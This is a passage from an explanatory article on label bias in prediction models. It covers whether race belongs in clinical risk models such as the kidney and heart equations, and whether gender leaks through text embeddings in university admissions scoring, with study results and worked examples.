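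The full model added race and allowed its effect to vary with cancer stage. The table gives the results when doctors monitor everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5 per cent. Net benefit is the benefit a model achieved minus the harm of unnecessary monitoring, as a percentage of the greatest possible benefit.

| Group | Recorded recurrence | Recurrences missed, without → with race | Net benefit, without → with race |
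|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% → 7.9% | 62.7 → 60.4 |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% → 7.0% | 72.5 → 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% → 9.2% | 65.2 → 66.2 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% → 1.6% | 65.7 → 67.5 |
| All | 11.2% | 7.2% → 7.3% | 65.4 → 64.6 |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. Adding race greatly improved calibration for Black patients. But the AUC stayed at 0.75 overall and fell from 0.79 to 0.76 for Black patients, and net benefit fell for both Black and White patients. Many of these differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, so the study is only weak evidence that patients of all races do better when a model uses race.

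Two models that let race change the effect of every other feature had a lower overall AUC of 0.73. They also failed to improve fairness, which the researchers attribute to the small number of patients in some groups. Manski's proof assumes that the doctor already knows each group's risk, but a developer has to estimate it, here from as few as 490 patients.

The researchers inferred recurrence from diagnosis codes and patterns of care rather than from examining every patient on a fixed schedule, and they say they do not know how errors in this method affect their results. If the method missed more recurrences among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, whose recorded rates were already higher, the case for including race would be stronger. If it instead counted some of their other hospital care as treatment for recurrence, part of the recorded gap would be false. All the patients had the same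 insurer, which probably reduces both problems. Reading the full medical notes of a random sample from each group would show which error is more common.

### Unequal records of family history

Race can also help a model correct errors in other features. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 Black and White adults in 12 southern states, most of whom had joined the study through community health centres. Black participants were less likely than White ones to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9 compared with 8.4 per cent), although they developed the disease slightly more often. They were also less likely to know their family history.

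A reported family history was associated with 74 per cent higher odds of developing colorectal cancer within ten years among White participants, but made almost no difference among Black participants. When a Black patient reports no family history, it may mean only that a relative's cancer was never diagnosed or discussed, so a doctor should be less reassured by that answer. A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, and that weight was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants.

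Zink and colleagues then compared a model without race to one that included race and let the weight on family history vary by race. The overall AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, but calibration improved for both groups. With race included, Black participants made up 74.4 per cent of the half with the highest predicted risk, compared with 66.1 per cent without it. Using race here steered care toward Black patients, rather than away from them as some critics fear.

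The error is in a feature, as in the version of the arrest model where policing distorted only past arrests, so training can correct it if the outcome is accurate. Zink and colleagues took cancer cases from state registries, death records and follow-up surveys, which together should miss fewer cases than one hospital's records. Their results also held when they defined the outcome in other ways. Any remaining undercount of cases among Black participants would probably strengthen the case for including race, because their recorded risk was already higher.

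But label bias could still explain part of the difference in how well family history predicts cancer. A White patient who reports an affected parent may later get more screening than a Black patient who reports the same, so doctors would find more of that patient's cancers. The models included colonoscopies before the study began but not later ones. More screening could also have the opposite effect, because doctors can prevent cancer by removing growths found during a colonoscopy. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* gives some independent support for a real difference, since family history was a useful predictor for European Americans but the selection procedure dropped it for African Americans.

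Whether race belongs in a model can depend on whether a biased measurement is a feature or the outcome. Pulse oximeters, for example, estimate blood oxygen through the skin. According to the National Academies' *History of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms and Their Impact on Achieving Health Equity*, manufacturers calibrated them on people with lighter skin, which put Black patients at greater risk of getting too little extra oxygen. A model that uses the readings to predict death could use race, or preferably skin tone, to correct errors in them, but a model trained to predict low readings would use the same information to reproduce those errors.

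### Race-free kidney equations

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes how the older equations gave Black patients results about 16 per cent higher than those of other patients with the same creatinine level. A higher result indicates healthier kidneys, so the adjustment could delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the profession's formal review of the practice to 2020. In 2021, a task force of two kidney organisations recommended that all American laboratories switch to an equation without race.

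The evidence is mostly against the common criticism that the old equations overestimated Black patients' kidney function, which *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a 2026 review, repeats. Researchers had fitted the equations to direct measurements of kidney function, not to diagnoses or costs. In their review, Coots and colleagues conclude that the equations with race were largely accurate for both Black and non-Black patients, and that estimates without race typically make Black patients' kidneys look less healthy than they are.

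Underestimating kidney function can also do harm. Manski and colleagues cite evidence that race-adjusted estimates allowed more Black patients to take metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors avoid when kidney function is poor. Removing the adjustment could lead hospitals to reject more Black kidney donors or give Black patients lower doses of chemotherapy.

A better solution is to measure cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle mass than creatinine does. Manski and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which race did not further improve equations that used cystatin C. Similarly, the factory that tests applicants' strength no longer needs to know their sex. But Basu writes in *Including race in clinical algorithms can both reduce and increase health inequities* (2023) that some excess error remained across races even with cystatin C.

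Old estimates of kidney function remain in medical records, and *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation*, another 2026 review, warns that new models may train on them. The same recorded estimate can mean different things depending on the patient's race and the year of the test. If the hospital kept the original creatinine results, a developer could use them to recalculate every estimate.

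### Race-free heart equations

In March 2026, American heart guidelines replaced the old risk model with the PREVENT equations, which leave out race. In the Undark opinion article *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the physician LaShyra Nolen writes that "once race was removed from the equation, the science got more accurate". The new equations may well be more accurate, but removing race was only one of many changes. The old model used studies that enrolled patients between 1968 and 1990, whereas PREVENT used data on 6 million people. PREVENT also added kidney health and postcode, and can predict heart failure. To isolate the effect of removing race, researchers would have to fit PREVENT to the same data with and without it.

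Another argument against the old model is that it gave Black and White patients with identical risk factors very different predictions. *Clinical algorithms should use social factors instead of race, study says* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Boston University researchers found these differences biologically implausible. But race can also be a proxy for living conditions and medical care, so only following patients to see who develops heart disease can show whether the predictions were wrong.

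PREVENT's developers report good calibration for Black patients. The review by Coots and colleagues cites an estimate that about 17 million adults would lose eligibility for statins or blood pressure drugs under the new equations, and that Black adults would lose it at a higher rate than White adults. Because the old model overestimated everyone's risk, many of these people may not have needed the drugs.

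A race adjustment can mislead even when the outcome is recorded reliably. One heart failure score predicts a lower risk of dying in hospital for Black patients because they died less often in the data used to build it. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients who reached specialist care in the hospitals that supplied the data had unusually good access to doctors and were healthier than most. If so, the score could underestimate the risk for Black patients at hospitals that mainly serve poor and uninsured people.

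### Adjusting the outcome by race

Some "race corrections" change the outcome instead of adding a feature. The National Football League's original settlement over brain injuries judged Black players' cognitive test scores against a different baseline, and some players were denied compensation as a result. Manski and colleagues call this *race-norming* and point out that it is a separate issue from prediction, so their argument does not support it.

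Lung tests raised a similar problem, because laboratories compared Black patients with a lower standard of normal function. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that doctors underdiagnosed lung disease in Black patients, and that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that race should not be used to interpret the tests. If a developer trained a model on the old diagnoses, adding race would help the model repeat the underdiagnosis.

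Doctors' decisions can also affect the outcome a model predicts. A widely used calculator predicted a lower chance of vaginal birth after a caesarean for Black and Hispanic women. That outcome depends partly on when a doctor decides to stop labour and operate. If doctors operate sooner on Black women, race will predict the recorded outcome without showing what would have happened under equal treatment. The calculator's developers have since produced a version without race that is about as accurate overall, though they did not report its accuracy for each group.

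### Moral and legal reasons

Some reasons for leaving race out would remain even if including it improved every prediction. The American Medical Association's *Call race-based algorithms what they are* argues that these algorithms reinforce racial essentialism, the belief that races differ by nature. Nolen describes having to ask patients their race, or guess it, at the end of an appointment. Guessing can also reduce accuracy, because a model's estimates apply only if the doctor classifies patients the same way they were classified in the training data. For statins, where using race gains about 2 per 10,000, even a modest moral objection could outweigh the benefit. It would take a much stronger objection to outweigh the larger gains under rationing.

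Other people object to unequal results. In an invented example from Manski and colleagues, Black patients do best on a dose of 4, which gives them a health score of 8, and White patients do best on a dose of 2, which gives them a score of 10. Giving everyone a dose of 3.5 removes the gap but lowers both groups' scores to 7.75. Someone might still prefer equality, but should admit that it makes both groups less healthy.

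Kidney transplants involve a harder choice, because a kidney given to one patient is not available to another. Nolen cites studies suggesting that race-free estimates gave Black patients faster access to transplants and may have saved lives. These benefits could be a good reason for the change, but they don't show that the estimates are more accurate. Coots and colleagues argue that policymakers who want a more equal allocation should choose it openly, since an inaccurate estimate also affects drug doses and diagnoses.

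American law does not forbid every use of race. In 2022, the federal health department proposed a ban on discrimination through clinical algorithms, but noted that using race could be justified, for example to identify and address health disparities. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies also favors deciding case by case. The options in its report (CMSS 2023) include removing race, replacing it with social measures, retiring the algorithm and keeping race. The debate has continued since race-free equations were adopted, and Manski restated his case for including race in a 2025 paper, *What is the general Welfare?*

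Basu argues that whether to include race should depend on what a model is for. He uses the principle of equality of opportunity, which holds that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they cannot control. In his simulations, leaving race out of diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient already has a condition, increased inequity. Leaving it out of prognostic models, which predict future outcomes, also increased inequity when doctors used the models to compensate patients for disadvantage. But when doctors used a prognostic model to favour the patients likely to live longest after a transplant, including race could increase disparities.

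Basu's simulations varied how much information about people's circumstances was available, but his account of them does not cover outcomes that doctors record less completely for one group. Such gaps could reverse the recommendation about including race in a diagnostic model. If every patient in the training data had the same definitive test, race can help the model find disease it would otherwise miss. But if doctors tested Black patients less often, a model that includes race may assign them too low a risk and recommend against testing them.

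## University admissions and features extracted from text

A doctor can leave race out of a risk calculator by deleting one entry, but gender is harder to remove from a university application because the essays, letters of recommendation and CV all contain clues to it. People who build models to rank applicants often convert these documents into numbers first, and those numbers keep a lot of information that nobody chose to include.

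### Text embeddings

A *text embedding* is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a document, so that documents with similar content get similar lists. A prediction model can use each number as a feature. The individual numbers don't have meanings such as "years of work experience", so the person building the model cannot find the ones about gender and delete them.

An embedding of a short text can preserve almost everything in it. Elaasar and Lopes tested this in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) by training a model to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from embeddings of 1,536 numbers each. The model guesses the text, computes the embedding of its guess, compares it with the original embedding and revises the guess, up to five times. It recovered 47 per cent of health-related prompts and 24.5 per cent of general instructions word for word. The method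 comes from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), where it recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts in its best setting (a token is a word or part of a word). The embedding of a letter several pages long has only as many numbers as that of a single sentence, so it probably loses some details.

### Adding a known bias to admissions scores

Islev and colleagues studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy for the 2025–2026 admissions cycle. Each included a CV, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers gave each applicant between 4 and 20 points, and most applicants got between 10 and 17.

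Nobody knows how good each applicant really was, so the researchers treated the officers' scores as the true outcome and made a biased proxy from them. For each applicant, they drew a random number with mean b and standard deviation 1, and added it to the score if the applicant was a man or subtracted it if the applicant was a woman. They repeated the experiment with values of b from 0 to 2.5. At b = 1, a man's recorded score is on average two points higher than that of an equally good woman.

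They extracted the features with an OpenAI embedding model that produces up to 3,072 numbers per text. Because they had so few applicants, they kept only the first 250 numbers for each of the four kinds of document. Adding some structured data brought the total to about 1,000 features. They left out gender and other demographic information, which a real admissions model probably could not legally use. They fitted the models with ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients towards zero but, unlike the lasso, does not discard any.

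The embeddings predicted applicants' self-reported gender with an AUC of 99.6 per cent, so leaving out gender as a feature removed almost no information about gender from the model's inputs.

They then imagined admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As b increased, the proportion of women in the class fell steeply, reaching almost zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the class also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

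### How the bias reaches the predictions

Social scientists test employers for discrimination by sending out applications that are identical except for the name. Islev and colleagues tested their models in a similar way. A language model produced a male and a female version of each application by changing pronouns, titles, family terms and memberships such as fraternities and sororities. It also replaced the applicant's name with the name of a past applicant of the matching gender from the same country. They measured the bias of each tested model as its average prediction for the male versions minus its average for the female versions.

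A short formula links this bias to the error in the recorded scores. Let π be the probability, judging from the embedding, that an applicant is a man. The recorded score is too high by b on average if the applicant is a man and too low by b if she is a woman, so the expected error is

bπ − b(1 − π) = b(2π − 1).

A model trained on the recorded scores adds this amount to the prediction it would have made from the true scores. Switching an application from female to male raised π by an average of 0.912. The bias is therefore

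bias when trained on true scores + 2b × 0.912.

The features here reveal gender almost perfectly, so the model reproduces 91 per cent of the gap in the records. If they revealed nothing about gender, switching the version would not change π, and the second term would be zero.

The first term was not zero either. A model trained on the true scores rated the male version of an application 0.67 points lower than the female version. The table gives the total for several values of b. The biases the researchers measured almost exactly matched the formula's predictions.

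| b | Men's advantage in the recorded scores | Model's bias towards the male version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.37 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 3.89 |

In the second row, the two biases cancel out. A university that tested such a model by switching names and pronouns would find nothing wrong, even though its records favoured men by three-quarters of a point.

### Measures chosen with admissions staff

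Islev and colleagues built a new set of features containing only what the admissions staff considered important, instead of trying to remove gender from the embeddings. They read the evaluation guidelines, watched officers assess applications and took part in committee discussions. From this they compiled a list of 396 measures, which they call a rubric.

| Source | Number of measures | Examples |
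|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and academic record | 335 | grades in microeconomics or calculus, honours, rank of previous university |
| Letters of recommendation | 39 | strength of endorsement, mention of relevant technical skills |
| Essays | 14 | clarity, grammar, whether the essay answers the question |
| Work history | 8 | years in each sector, seniority |

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored every application on all 396 measures, and the researchers manually reviewed discrepancies between these scores and human assessments. None of the measures records gender, and prediction models based on them gave almost identical results for the male and female versions of an application.

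The researchers compared three sets of features: the embeddings alone, the 396 measures alone, and both together (the "kitchen sink"). Both models that used embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than the measures alone, but the measures alone predicted the true scores most accurately. The theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues predicts this reversal if the embeddings add no information about merit beyond what is in the measures.

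At every level of bias, the measures also produced the class with the highest average true score and the best balance of men and women. The results were similar when the researchers judged the class by grades and by scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate admissions.

Label bias may not explain the whole difference. The combined model had about 1,400 features for 1,112 applicants, so it was at some risk of overfitting even with ridge regression. With b set to 0 and many more applicants, the combined model should do at least as well as a model using the measures alone. If it did worse, something other than label bias or overfitting would be the cause.

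### Bias from missing features

The model was biased against men even though it was trained on the true scores. Islev and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something that officers reward and that is more common among women in this applicant pool. The model could partly make up for the missing information by using signs of gender. This is *omitted-variable bias*, in which a model lacks a relevant feature and attributes its effect to a correlated one.

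For a linear model, they show that the bias is the sum, over all the features, of

(average change in the feature when the application switches from female to male) × (the feature's weight in the model).

A number in the embedding contributes to the bias only if it both changes with gender cues and helps predict the score. The bias can arise even if the scores contain no errors.

The combined model supports their explanation. After the researchers added the 396 measures to the embeddings, the bias against men at b = 0 almost disappeared, although the embeddings still revealed gender. The measures included details of past academic performance that the embeddings had captured poorly. Without those details, the model had been using gender as a substitute, so the officers do not seem to have been biased against men.

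An invented example shows how adding features can remove one bias and introduce another. A programme has 100 male and 100 female applicants. The true score is 14 for applicants with public service experience and 12 for everyone else. Sixty of the women and 20 of the men have this experience. In the biased records, every man's score is one point higher than his true score and every woman's is one point lower than hers. The last two columns of the table are for models trained on the biased records.

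| Features used | Men's advantage over equally good women, trained on true scores | The same, trained on biased scores | Mean squared error on biased scores | Mean squared error on true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of gender | −0.8 | +1.2 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Public service | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0 | +2.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With the true scores, a model that uses only signs of gender underrates men, and adding public service corrects this. With the biased scores, adding public service increases men's advantage from 1.2 to 2 points, because women no longer get credit for experience that was missing from the model's inputs. Using public service alone predicts merit best, although it predicts the biased records worst.

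Even the model that uses only public service undervalues that experience, at about 1.2 points instead of 2. Three-quarters of the people with the experience are women, so the biased records lower the average score of everyone who has it. Islev and colleagues warn that biased scores can distort the weights on legitimate criteria. In their data, the proportion of women admitted on the 396 measures stayed stable as the bias grew, so the distortion was probably small.

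Studies that try to detect discrimination can also make both kinds of error. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, describe how a comparison between groups can mislead if it fails to adjust for a relevant factor or adjusts for an irrelevant one. They found that traditional tests could give misleading results when applied to data on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City.

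Missing features may also explain a well-known failure at Amazon. Reuters reported in 2018 that an experimental hiring model there marked down CVs containing words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that Amazon's past hiring decisions were biased. Islev and colleagues point out that a model trained on unbiased decisions could do the same if it lacked job-relevant features that were correlated with gender, though they do not claim to know which explanation is correct.

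The right fix depends on what caused the penalty. If the model lacked relevant information, Amazon should have added features. If the hiring records were biased, Amazon should have removed the features that revealed gender or found a better outcome to predict. Adding good measures of ability would help to distinguish the two causes, because it should shrink the penalty if information was missing but not if the records were biased.

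### Redaction, averaging and forced independence

Embeddings can still predict gender after the simplest fix, which is to remove signs of gender from the documents first. When Islev and colleagues replaced names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they", the new embeddings predicted gender with an AUC of 81.2 per cent. If two redacted applications are equally good, but one looks 80 per cent likely to come from a man and the other 20 per cent, the formula above gives the first an advantage of 1.2b points. The redacted model would still perfectly pass the test of switching names and pronouns, because redaction makes the two versions identical.

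*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signs of gender remained in 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology training programme after explicitly male terms were changed to female ones. Language models trained to guess the applicant's gender from the altered letters reached an accuracy of 68 per cent at best. That figure is weak evidence, because 69 per cent of the letters were about men, so always guessing "male" would have been right 69 per cent of the time. The AUC for the redacted admissions applications does not have this problem. Alexander and colleagues still conclude that their models did better than chance, but they rely more on a score that gives the two genders equal weight.

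The words that indicated that an applicant was a woman included "emotional" and "humanitarian". A university could delete these too, but humanitarian work may be a good reason to admit someone to a master's programme in public policy. When Alexander and colleagues removed the most revealing words and retrained the models, accuracy fell by at most 5.5 per cent.

Another option is to leave the documents alone and average the model's predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This also guarantees that switching the version has no effect. Islev and colleagues found that averaging generally worked better than redaction, but it admitted far fewer women than using the 396 measures did, and the admitted class had much weaker academic records. The embedding model had been raising its predictions for women to account for strengths it could not measure directly, and averaging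 removed that adjustment without supplying the missing information about those strengths.

Forced independence goes further and transforms the features until they carry no information about gender. Any admissions rule based on them must admit men and women in proportion to their numbers among applicants. If women make up half the applicants but 60 per cent of the best fifth, the rule will fill only half the places with women. Because of this drawback, Islev and colleagues did not test the method. They add that it might count as illegal balancing by gender or race, though they cite court decisions that may support the opposite view.

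*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves that such methods harm accuracy if they remove group information that the model would have used. The proof assumes that new cases resemble the training data. Under label bias, the true outcomes differ systematically from the outcomes recorded in the training data, so the proof does not rule out that removing group information improves predictions of the true outcomes.

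Another approach is to use group membership to learn the bias, instead of trying to hide group membership. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that outline objects in images, such as skin lesions, where annotators may draw looser outlines for some groups. The model learns a labelling style for each group, then applies the style of one reference group to everyone. Someone has to know or guess which group has the better labels. An admissions model could similarly learn separate adjustments for men and women, then apply the men's adjustment to everyone. But if the model lacked relevant information, the difference between the adjustments would combine the bias in the records with real differences in merit, and removing it would hurt women just as averaging did.

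### Experiments with features that reveal the group

The formula for admissions is a case of a more general rule in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023). If a model does not have a person's group as a feature, its prediction is a weighted average of the recorded rates for similar people in each group:

P(label | features) = Σ P(label | features, group) × P(group | features).

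This explains why the damage in the medical imaging experiment mentioned earlier depended on how well a model could identify the mislabelled group. Jones and colleagues ran the same kind of test on eleven combinations of medical images and groups, and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9.

That does not make a redacted application with an AUC of 0.81 safe. Most labels in the medical images were still correct and could outweigh the wrong ones, but the researchers had changed every score in the admissions experiment.

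Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on a wider range of data in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. ("Proxies" here means features that reveal a person's group, not stand-ins for an outcome.) They relabelled some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative in the training data, then tested the models on the original labels. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the two groups' true positive rates (the share of real positives that a model identifies).

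| Prediction task and groups | AUC for predicting the group | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% relabelled | Gap, all relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in chest X-rays, by sex | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| High income, by marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Low violent crime in an area, by race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| High income, by sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Type of skin condition, by skin tone | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
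| Good credit risk, by age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| No reoffending (COMPAS data), by race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The gap grew most where the features revealed the group most clearly. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with sex from the income data, one at a time, relabelling had less effect on the gap. In the employment data, where the features revealed little about race, removing features made much less difference.

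Predictions can get much worse for both groups even when the gap between them is small. In the COMPAS data, relabelling all of the Black defendants' positive cases reduced the true positive rate from 68 to 7 per cent for Black defendants and from 85 to 22 per cent for white defendants. Balanced accuracy fell from 67 to 55 per cent. For income by sex, where the gap grew greatly, balanced accuracy fell only from 77 to 73 per cent. So removing features that reveal the group spreads the error over more people. That improves accuracy when correct labels from the rest of the population can outweigh the wrong ones, but it may not help when a large share of the labels is wrong.

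The experiment also tested leaving out people instead of features. When 20 per cent of the disadvantaged group's positives were relabelled, dropping the whole group from the training data gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. Most of the differences were within the margin of error, so this only weakly suggests that leaving out biased cases can be better than training on them.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, made a cleaner comparison using about 192,000 mammograms and the task of recognising dense breast tissue. A model could identify perfectly which of three manufacturers' machines had taken an image. The researchers mislabelled 30 per cent of patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense, in one group at a time. When the group was Fujifilm images, which made up under 3 per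 cent of the data, its true positive rate fell from 92 to 75 per cent, and the other two groups' rates hardly changed. When the group was a random third of all images, which no model could identify, its rate fell only from 91.6 to 91.0 per cent.

Those results depend on using correct labels to set the cut-off between "dense" and "not dense". When Stanley and colleagues used biased labels, the rate in the random groups fell to about 83 per cent. The worst case was bias in the labels for images from Hologic machines, which made up 89 per cent of the data. Their true positive rate fell from 90 per cent with a correct cut-off to 52 per cent with a biased one. Hiding the group from a model therefore does not prevent the errors caused by a badly chosen cut-off.

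### Limits of the admissions study

The bias in the admissions study was artificial and depended only on an applicant's gender and chance. A real admissions officer might instead undervalue particular kinds of experience or be harsher on women with average grades. Islev and colleagues expect the same general pattern with other forms of bias, but biases tied to legitimate criteria would distort the weights on the 396 measures more directly.

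Building the list also takes time and expert judgement, and only part of the work can be automated. If the staff forget a relevant criterion, the model loses that information and may use other measures as proxies for it. A list without group membership is also unsuitable where using group membership is justified, as in some of the medical models or in affirmative action. Writing the list has the advantage of making the staff discuss what should count.

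The language model that scores the measures could add bias. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade American school essays against a rubric and, in separate sessions, guess whether the writer was a native English speaker. Scoring bias by first language was larger for the essays where it guessed correctly. This is a reason to compare a language model's scores with those of careful human readers for each group. It does not prove that GPT-4o marked writers down for being non-native, since the essays that are easiest to identify probably also contain the most unusual English.

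In the admissions study, switching gender cues barely affected predictions from the measures, which is good evidence against gender bias. The researchers changed only those cues and kept each applicant's country the same, so they didn't test for bias by first language or nationality. Only 14 of the 396 measures come from essays, so bias in grading the essays might have a limited effect.

It is harder to check whether the officers' scores were the right outcome to predict. The officers worked at the same programme as the staff who helped to write the list, so the list unsurprisingly predicted their scores well. If the officers overrate applicants from famous universities, a list that includes the rank of the previous university can reproduce that error, and both the scores and the predictions will look correct. The programme could compare its scores with students' later performance, but only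 for the applicants it admitted.
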